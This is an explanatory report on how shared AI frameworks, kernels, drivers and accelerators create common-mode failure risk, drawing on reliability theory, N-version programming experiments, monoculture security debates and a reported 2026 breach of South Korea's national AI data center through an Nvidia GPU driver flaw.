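# Shared AI frameworks, kernels and accelerators as points of common failure

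## The layers of AI hardware and software, and how failures become shared

Large AI models run on layers of hardware and software that most of their developers did not build. The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common accelerators. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei has Ascend. The top layer is the framework, the software library developers use to write the code for a model and its training. The best known is PyTorch, which began at Meta. The layer between them is a platform for programming the chip. For Nvidia's GPUs this is CUDA, which bundles a compiler, a runtime and libraries.

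Sharing these layers saves a great deal of work, because each developer benefits from everyone else's debugging. It also means that a single flaw, such as a security hole or an arithmetic error that nobody notices during training, can affect many developers at once. How far a flaw spreads depends on which developers use which components at each layer.

### One training step from top to bottom

A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

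The training step starts in the framework. The developer writes the model as a series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and the framework runs them to get a prediction and an error. It also records how each operation depends on the ones before it, so that it can work backwards and compute a gradient. The gradient gives how much the error would change if each weight moved a little.

The largest models do not fit on one chip. A training library, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, splits the weights and the examples across thousands of chips. It also saves the state of the run at intervals, so that the run does not lose weeks of work when a machine breaks.

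The framework carries out an operation by calling a kernel, a small program that performs it on an accelerator. Nvidia supplies libraries of ready-made kernels, and developers who want more speed write their own. A compiler translates kernels and framework code into instructions for the particular chip. It often fuses several operations into one so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes how Google uses the XLA compiler to optimize whole programs, while engineers write kernels by hand in a language named Pallas for operations that XLA cannot yet handle well.

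Each chip now has gradients for its own share of the examples. A communication library adds them up and gives every chip the total, so an error in this sum enters the whole model at once. Below this software is the driver, the privileged software through which the operating system controls a chip. It loads the compiled programs and reserves memory for them. Its privileges make it an attractive target, since a vulnerability in the driver may give an attacker access to the whole machine.

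Finally, the chip does the arithmetic on numbers stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Each of Google's Ironwood TPU chips has 192 GiB of HBM, with a bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes a second. Google can join 9,216 of these chips into one machine.

These are the usual components for three suppliers:

| Layer | Nvidia | Google | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
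| Framework | PyTorch | JAX; also PyTorch | MindSpore; also PyTorch |
| Training library | Megatron-LM | MaxText | MindSpeed |
| Kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN; custom work in Triton or CUDA C++ | XLA output; custom work in Pallas | CANN libraries; custom work in Ascend C |
| Compiler | CUDA compiler | XLA; Mosaic for Pallas | CANN compilers |
| Communication library | NCCL | XLA collectives over Google's inter-chip links | HCCL |
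| Driver | Nvidia GPU driver | TPU driver and libtpu runtime | Ascend driver |
| Chip | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Ironwood TPU | Ascend 910 and 950 series |
| Memory | HBM | HBM | HBM |

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. PyTorch appears in all three columns, so a fault in its chip-independent code could reach users of all three chips. Sharing also happens below the framework layer. Gupta and Krishnan describe a version of vLLM, a popular inference engine (software that runs a trained model for users), that translates both JAX and PyTorch models for TPUs through one common backend. A bug in that backend would affect teams using either framework.

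Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs also share a manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

### How much depends on PyTorch and CUDA

Not all frontier models depend on PyTorch and CUDA. Google's are the clearest exception. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists TPUs as the training hardware, and JAX and Pathways (Google's system for coordinating many chips) as the software. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a robotics model that Google derived from Gemini 3.5 Flash, lists the same hardware and software. Anthropic is a partial exception because it trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs, according to its announcement of a purchase of more TPU capacity (Anthropic, 2026).

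Nvidia is still by far the largest single dependence. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of one TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100s. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100 equivalents and Google had about 3.7 million in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world total at roughly 20 million, so Nvidia's share was about 65 percent and Google's was 18 or 19 percent. Amazon, AMD and Huawei made up most of the rest.

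The figures are about a year old, and the market is growing fast. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, puts Nvidia at 65.5 percent of the computing power shipped by five designers. Its figures imply about 22 percent for Google, 5 percent each for AMD and Amazon, and 3 percent for Huawei. Google may have been gaining a little, but the difference is well within the error of such estimates, because most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. The measure also relies on the chips' stated specifications, and Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, whose volumes are small.

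A share of computing power is not a share of models, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million or so H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Much of the remainder serves advertising, recommendations and ordinary cloud customers. For the leading developers themselves, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates:

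| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (million H100 equivalents, 90% range) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | About half Trainium2; the rest Nvidia and TPU |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia; about a fifth AMD |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia |

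OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the three companies that rely mainly on Nvidia, hold about 55 percent of the group's computing power.

Even these numbers do not measure how many models depend on each chip, because the same chips are used for research, training and inference. A single training run may also need only a small fraction of a company's fleet, so a chip with a tiny market share can support an important model. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that Meta's fleet reached at least 500,000 H100 equivalents by the end of that year.

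Counting models directly is difficult because many developers don't disclose the hardware they used. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues searched the documentation, papers and code of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for traces of the training hardware. They found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 models. At least 40 percent of the models had no usable sign of any hardware, so Nvidia accounts for at least two thirds of those that did.

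The method probably overstates Nvidia's share because it treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips. Such a mention can come from instructions for running a model, which can be done on different chips from those that trained it. Popular open models are also not frontier models, whose training hardware is no better documented. OpenAI and Anthropic both have public links to several chip suppliers, but Ríos and colleagues point out that neither discloses which hardware trained which model.

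Nvidia's dominance appears greatest in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the mentions of AI chips in open papers this year. The same index has TPU mentions falling by 7 percent in a period when Google was training its leading models on TPUs, so papers are a poor guide to what closed developers do. Contracts suggest that future hardware will be more varied. Of the 26 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI has contracted in deals with disclosed sizes, 10 are for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD's and 10 for custom chips from Broadcom. Most of this capacity does not exist yet. If the Broadcom chips arrive, OpenAI will have reduced its dependence on Nvidia partly by relying on the company that supplies Google's TPUs.

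These figures all count chips, and PyTorch's share is harder to establish. There is reason to think it reaches further than CUDA. The traces that Ríos and colleagues searched for include PyTorch adapters for Amazon's chips and for those of two Chinese designers, Cambricon and Moore Threads. A developer can stop using CUDA and keep PyTorch, and for most teams that is the easier way to move, since the model code can stay largely as it is.

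### What common-mode failure means

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component or a cause. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers install two pumps in case one breaks, but the same flood can stop both. These engineers more often use the term "common cause failure". In their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen treat common-mode failure as a subcategory of common cause failure and say that the broader term has no agreed definition.

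Two failures A and B are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A) × P(B). A common cause makes the probability of both higher than that, because if one system has failed, the other is more likely to have failed too.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guide *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* adds two conditions. The failures must happen at the same time or close together, and the shared cause must not be the failure of another component in the system. If one developer's outage sends so many users to a second developer that its servers fail too, that is a cascade, which calls for different remedies.

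Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause, such as a programming error, and a coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes several systems to the root cause. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, hardware, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Two developers with entirely different chips may still share some of these.

It helps to separate four kinds of common-mode failure in AI systems, because they differ in how they start and what would prevent them.

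An exploitable flaw is a mistake in shared code that lets an attacker in. Every user of the code is vulnerable from the day the flaw ships, but it causes harm only where somebody attacks, and developers who install the fix in time avoid that harm. A widely used driver is a more valuable target for attackers, but it also gets more scrutiny from people trying to find its flaws first.

A silent error occurs when software or a chip returns a wrong result without warning. It can happen without an attack, and developers may go on training for weeks before they notice. The layers beneath a model can greatly change its behaviour. Ríos and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored anywhere from roughly 0 to 85 percent on the same set of hard science questions, depending on which company was running it. Those differences were between individual companies' setups. A silent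 error becomes a common-mode failure when the fault is in something the companies share, such as a kernel library or a chip design, rather than in one worn-out chip in one data center.

Outages are easier to see, and the coupling factor is often a shared provider of computing power. OpenAI rents its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has relied on Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. Although the two companies use quite different mixes of chips, a serious failure at CoreWeave could affect both. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

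A supplier could also cause a shared failure deliberately. It could withhold updates or refuse further sales, either by choice or because a government ordered it to. If the chips contained a remote shutdown mechanism, the supplier could switch them off. Any of these actions could affect every customer at once or only selected ones. Buying from several suppliers gives little protection if they all answer to the same government, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American companies.

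### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a common cause matters. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β (beta) is the fraction of the component's failures that come from a common cause. Fleming's model applies to failure rates, but the same split works for the probability p that a system fails within a period such as a year, as long as p is small.

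Take two AI developers, each with probability p of a serious failure in a given year. They can fail together in two ways. The common cause may strike, with probability βp, or each may fail separately in the same year, with probability (1 − β)p × (1 − β)p. The probability that both fail is therefore about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For three developers the second term becomes ((1 − β)p)³, and the first stays as it is. With p = 0.01, a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure for each developer, the results are:

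| β | Both of two developers fail | All three developers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

If only a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), a joint failure of two developers is about eleven times as likely as it would be under independence, and a joint failure of three is about a thousand times as likely. Adding a third developer would make total failure a hundred times rarer under independence, but it barely helps at β = 0.1, because the joint probability cannot fall below βp however many developers there are. Even when β is only about equal to p, the common cause contributes as much to a joint failure of two developers as coincidence does.

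The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much reliability the two developers could give up for diversity. If they replaced their shared stack with separate ones that had no common cause of failure, the new software would have fewer users and would probably fail more often. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.01 on the shared stack, the separate stacks could each fail with probability 0.033, more than three times as often, before both were as likely to fail together as they had been on the shared stack. Each developer would be worse off with a less reliable stack, but a country or a hospital system that needs at least one working supplier might still prefer the separate stacks.

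For industrial safety equipment, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, ranges from 0.1 percent at best to 30 percent at worst. Humphreys gives operating procedures more weight than similarity of design, which suggests that using different chips may not be enough on its own. All these scores come from expert judgment about industrial equipment and may not apply to software that thousands of teams copy exactly.

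The model is also crude in assuming that a common cause makes every system fail. A flaw in Nvidia's driver might affect OpenAI and Meta but not Google's TPU clusters. A more accurate version would need a separate β for each pair of developers, at each layer and for each kind of failure. Even that version would poorly describe deliberate control by a supplier, because a supplier's decision is not a random event with a stable rate.

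Nobody has measured β for AI stacks. Measuring it would require collecting failure records from many developers and identifying which failures had a shared cause. The nuclear industry has pooled such records in an international data exchange since 1994, but AI developers often do not disclose even which chips they trained on.

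## Do separately built systems fail independently?

Buying AI systems from several developers protects against common-mode failure only if those systems tend to fail at different times. In the 1980s, when aircraft makers and railways were starting to trust computers with safety, software engineers tested a version of the assumption that systems built by different people from different parts will fail at different times. Some of them used N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and takes a vote on the answer. With three versions, the other two can outvote one that is wrong.

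The reliability calculations for such systems usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks them against 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another.

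Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran every program on one million more inputs, which they equate to about twenty years of operation. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, or seven inputs in 10,000. Under independence, more than one program would have failed on about 127 of the million inputs. In fact this happened on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many:

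| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs on which several programs failed, n is the total number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a multiple failure under independence. The statistic gives the distance between result and prediction in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level, and the experiment gave 100.51.

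Shared teaching at one university does not explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, also failed on all of them. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3.

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but occasionally differ on a computer with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. Engineers who write kernels for different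 accelerators also work with limited precision, so they could plausibly make the same kind of mistake independently.

Diversity still helped a great deal. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs into three-version systems with a majority vote, the average failure rate fell to 0.00004, according to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. That is nearly twenty times better than the average single program, but it would have been more than 600 times better if the programs had failed independently. The systems also varied widely in reliability. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, points out that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

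### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that N-version programming requires a disciplined process, with strict rules on communication and thorough testing, which would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a program in six different languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

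Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test. A vote compares outputs, and two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated, and some were in parts of the programs that did different jobs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), which they wrote with Susan Brilliant, examines why such faults made programs fail together. The UCLA group had not published failure rates for its six programs or tested whether they failed independently, so its results could not contradict the earlier results.

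The complaint about quality was also weak. The 27 programs failed far less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, where the average failure rate was 0.27, though Knight and Leveson concede that Kelly may have chosen difficult test cases. It is also unclear whether more testing would have helped, since a study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause joint failures. Testers probably miss the same cases that several programmers overlook.

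The best answer to the critics is a second experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group under David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the group used a method close to the one UCLA recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

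The programmers were mostly students, and their programs ran to a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. The factor of ten therefore can't tell us how often two AI frameworks with millions of lines of code fail together. The size of the effect also remained in dispute. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called fault correlation a "debatable topic".

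### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written independently do not fail independently. They considered all the programs that different teams might write for a task, and defined θ(x) as the fraction of those programs that fail on input x. θ(x) is close to zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

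Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. By the definition of variance, this is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

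Here E means the average over inputs. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds this, and it is never negative. Two programs fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally hard.

Suppose half of all programs fail on 1 percent of inputs and no program ever fails on the rest. Then:

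- E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- (E[θ])² = 0.000025
- E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

Joint failures are a hundred times as common as independence predicts. If one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing on it rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. In the beta-factor model, this pair would have a β of about one half, even though the two programs share no code.

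Separately built programs that rarely fail can still fail together if their failures are concentrated on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it would take 17 versions. Voting can also do harm, because if more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

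### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams draw on the same pool of methods, so that what is hard for one team is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If team A uses one method and team B another, each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

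P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, two systems fail together less often than independent ones would.

The earlier example shows how much depends on the overlap. Let each method have a 50 percent failure rate on its own hard 1 percent of inputs and never fail elsewhere:

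| Share of all inputs that are hard for both methods | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same hard inputs) | 0.0025 | 100 times |
| 0.5% | 0.00125 | 50 times |
| 0.01% | 0.000025 | equal |
| 0% | 0 | no joint failures |

If two methods have the same hard inputs, making half of those inputs differ between them only halves their joint failures. The methods would fail independently only if they shared just one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

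There is little evidence that real methods differ enough to make the covariance negative. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from another experiment, which they call contrived. They think nobody could currently justify assuming a negative value for a real system. But they also think different methods will always differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them, and for two equally reliable methods that is enough to improve on the Eckhardt and Lee result. Huawei's Ascend chips are deliberately designed differently from Nvidia's, so they could bring such a gain if the engineers behind both do not struggle with the same problems.

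As with the separate stacks in the beta-factor example, the gain from diversity has to outweigh any loss of reliability. If one method produces much less reliable programs, two programs written by different methods may fail together more often than two written by separate teams using the better method. Separating teams also makes it harder for engineers to talk to one another. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it considered communication between software and system engineers an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which would affect every version. Both companies used different types of processor.

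### The security argument over monoculture

All these models treat inputs as arriving by chance. An attacker looks for the rare input that makes a system fail and sends it on purpose. A flaw that would cause a failure once in a million years of ordinary use may therefore let an attacker break into every system that contains it.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied this reasoning to Microsoft, whose Windows then accounted for at least 94 percent of consumer operating systems. The report argued that farmers who grow more than one crop do not lose everything to a single blight, and that computer users need the same protection. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because the next computer was likely to be running the software they attacked. Extra computers are no protection if they have the same flaw, so the report called for governments to reduce their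 dependence on one supplier. The trade association that published it had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, although it said Geer and his colleagues had reached their conclusions independently.

Schneier, one of those authors, later qualified his view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), his half of a debate with the security expert Marcus Ranum, he still calls monoculture dangerous but finds three flaws in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, and defenders can develop and distribute fixes quickly. The Storm worm hit at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, a choice between two or three products provides nothing like the genetic variety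 of a wild species, and it gives an attacker more places to try.

The last objection depends on what the defender fears. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one stack. If two AI developers share a stack, there is a 10 percent chance that both are exposed. If they use separate stacks with independent flaws, the chance that both are exposed drops to 1 percent, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 19 percent. Separate stacks are therefore better for a hospital that can switch between the two developers, but worse for a government that fears the theft of a dangerous model from either of them.

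The effect of standardization also depends on the type of attack. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that Fred Schneider and Ken Birman held on the US Air Force's plan to standardize its desktop computers. They separated attacks on badly configured machines from attacks on flaws in the software itself. Standardization helps against the first kind, since a few experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone, but it amplifies the second. The report left out patch management, so its case for standardization does not depend on faster repairs.

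Their remedy was to keep the common platform and vary it automatically, for example by having each computer place a program at random locations in memory. An attack that relies on exact locations will then often crash the program instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination "a very sensible defense". But it does not protect against faults that occur without an attacker, and the workshop report acknowledges that a crash may be just as damaging when a system has to stay available.

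In July 2024, computers at many organizations failed at the same time because they ran the same security software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to this software, which runs with high privileges on Windows, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The crashes still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, because many large organizations were CrowdStrike customers.

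The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* describes the CrowdStrike outage as a variation on the usual monoculture story because no attacker was involved. A month before it, a CrowdStrike executive had warned against systems that "risk crumbling from a single point of failure". The outage also weakens two of Schneier's points. He listed different security products among the things that make computers differ, but here the security product was the shared component. He also noted that updating millions of machines quickly normally limits the damage from a flaw, but here a fast update spread the flaw. Staging updates reduces this risk but leaves the last machines exposed to known flaws for longer.

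### When AI finds flaws cheaply

Much of the security value of diversity comes from forcing attackers to find a separate flaw in each system. AI that finds flaws with little effort makes a second stack a much smaller obstacle.

In the earlier calculation, AI raises the attacker's chance of breaking into a given stack from 10 to 90 percent. The chance that two developers are both exposed is then 81 percent if they use separate stacks and 90 percent if they share one. Separate stacks made a double break-in ten times less likely before the increase, but only 10 percent less likely after it.

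Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and they can start before they release the software. If two systems run on independent stacks, each with a 10 percent chance of a break-in, the chance that attackers break into both is 1 percent. Cutting the chance of a break-in on a single shared stack from 10 percent to 1 percent would protect against this equally well, without giving attackers an additional target. A widely used stack may benefit most, because one repair helps all its users and its owner can afford more searching. But inexpensive searching also lets the small team behind a less common stack find flaws that it could never have paid experts to look for.

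Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will depend on how long users take to install fixes. An AI system may write a fix within hours, but a developer in the middle of a training run might wait weeks before changing a driver on thousands of machines. Once the fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw, and AI makes that faster too. Until the fix is installed, separate stacks still help if the attacker has found a way into only one of them. They also still help with accidents like CrowdStrike's, because no attacker is looking for a flaw in the second system.

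AI also makes it cheaper to write diverse versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing N versions was a major obstacle to the method, and that people have begun experimenting with language models that produce many versions. This weakens Schneier's objection about expense, though somebody still has to maintain each version. Using one model to write them may also create a new common cause of failure. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes despite working on opposite sides of the United States and differing widely in education and experience. Two programs from one language model are likely to have more in common than theirs did. If the same model also reviews both programs, it may miss the same flaw in each. Developers who want the benefit that Littlewood and Miller describe would probably need different models,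 or different people, to write and check each version.

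## Security flaws in Nvidia's drivers and memory

Nvidia's GPU driver runs on most of the world's AI servers, so one flaw in it can expose many developers and cloud providers at once. In late November 2026 an attacker used such a flaw to break into South Korea's national AI data center. Nvidia can fix driver flaws with updates, but some of its cards also have a weakness in their memory chips that no update can remove.

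### The breach in Gwangju

NHN Cloud, a subsidiary of the South Korean internet company NHN, runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The center opened in October 2023 as part of the government's AI industry program, and about 200 institutions and commercial clients use it, according to Faisal (2026) in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*. It has 107 petabytes of storage and can do 88.5 million billion calculations a second (88.5 petaflops), according to asiae.co.kr's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*.

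Most of what is known about the hack of NHN Cloud's Gwangju data center comes from the company's notice to customers, quoted in the Herald Business article *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중* (이, 2026). The attacker used a vulnerability in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container. A container isolates a program but still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. NHN Cloud also found malicious code on some of its hypervisors, which divide a physical server into virtual machines rented to different customers and keep them apart. Some customers' virtual machines on the affected hypervisors had communicated with an outside system.

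NHN Cloud at first said it had found no leak of personal data. Two days after the notice, the payment service NHN Payco, which belongs to the same group, disclosed that an attacker had taken the personal data of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. These are the main events, in Korean time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 a.m. | First known attempt to break in |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms the breach |
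| 5 December, about 2 to 6 p.m. | Data leaves Payco's servers |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice; Payco discovers the leak |
| 8 December | Payco discloses the leak |

Payco has not said which company runs the infrastructure that the attacker entered (김, 2026, *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*). But Payco and NHN Cloud give the same minute for the start of the attack, and a Yonhap news agency report (이, 2026, *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)*) attributes the leak to the hack of NHN Cloud's data center. Payco says the attacker exploited a software vulnerability to gain administrator rights and then installed malware in the part of the system that manages the servers.

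If the reported connection is right, a flaw in software for AI chips helped expose the data of a payment service's customers. Payco limited the damage by encrypting names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and it says the attacker did not get the keys. Birth dates and nationalities were not encrypted.

In *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud has not identified the flaw or the driver version, said how many customers' systems the attacker reached, or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. It is also unclear how the attacker got into the container. A driver does not normally accept connections from the internet, so an attacker usually needs to be running a program on the machine already to exploit a driver flaw. Driver flaws are therefore better known as a way to escape a container than to enter one. The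 attacker may have rented capacity as an ordinary customer, or broken into a customer's account first. A short item in the Chinese business press, 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, summarizes the notice differently, saying that the driver flaw led directly to the hypervisor.

South Korea had wanted the center partly for independence. The Russian technology site CNews, in *Национальный ЦОД целой страны взломали хакеры благодаря кривым драйверам Nvidia* (2026), describes it as a protected sovereign resource. A domestic operator on domestic soil gives a country control over who may use the machines and which laws apply to the data, but not over the driver. Nvidia publishes the source code of the part of the driver that runs inside the operating-system kernel, so NHN Cloud's engineers could in principle inspect that part, but much of the work happens in GPU firmware and in libraries whose source Nvidia does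 not publish.

NHN Cloud buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and the rest from Intel and from British and Korean companies, according to 钛媒体. A server with only non-Nvidia chips has no reason to run Nvidia's driver, so the flaw would not have given an attacker a direct way into it. That protection is weaker if the same management system controls all the servers, because an attacker with administrator rights could then move from one kind of server to the other.

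Every operator running the same driver version presumably had the same flaw, but NHN Cloud is the only one known to have been breached through it. The harm depended on whom the attacker chose and what the attacker could reach from the first machine. Within NHN Cloud, though, the harm does look like a common-mode failure, because one intrusion affected several customers who had nothing else in common.

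### Why a GPU driver is a shared weak point

Before a program can use a GPU, it must request GPU memory and a command queue from the driver. The driver reserves the memory and records the reservation in page tables, which the GPU uses to determine what memory each program may access. The program can then send most commands straight to the queue, but it must go through the driver again to get more memory. When customers share a machine, all their work depends on these steps, and the driver must keep each customer's work separate from the others'.

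To do this, the driver needs very high privileges, and part of it runs inside the operating-system kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, so programs in different containers send their requests to the same copy of the driver. If the driver mishandles a request, the program that sent it may be able to read or change memory belonging to the host or another customer. KBY Technologies considers this a plausible route for the attack in Gwangju, but stresses that NHN Cloud has not confirmed it.

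Virtual machines can provide more protection, depending on how the cloud provider sets them up. If the provider assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, that machine loads its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that copy gains control of one virtual machine and still has to get past the hypervisor. But if several virtual machines share a GPU, Nvidia's software for dividing it up runs on the host and handles requests from all of them, so a flaw in that software is more dangerous.

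Sharing a server also increases the chance of having a dangerous neighbour. Suppose each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attacker or of letting one in. If 20 customers share a server, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. A developer who fills whole servers with its own work avoids most of this risk, so the same flaw in the same driver can be urgent for a cloud provider and much less so for a company that trains its models on private machines. Such a company still has to worry about stolen employee accounts and about hostile code in the packages it installs.

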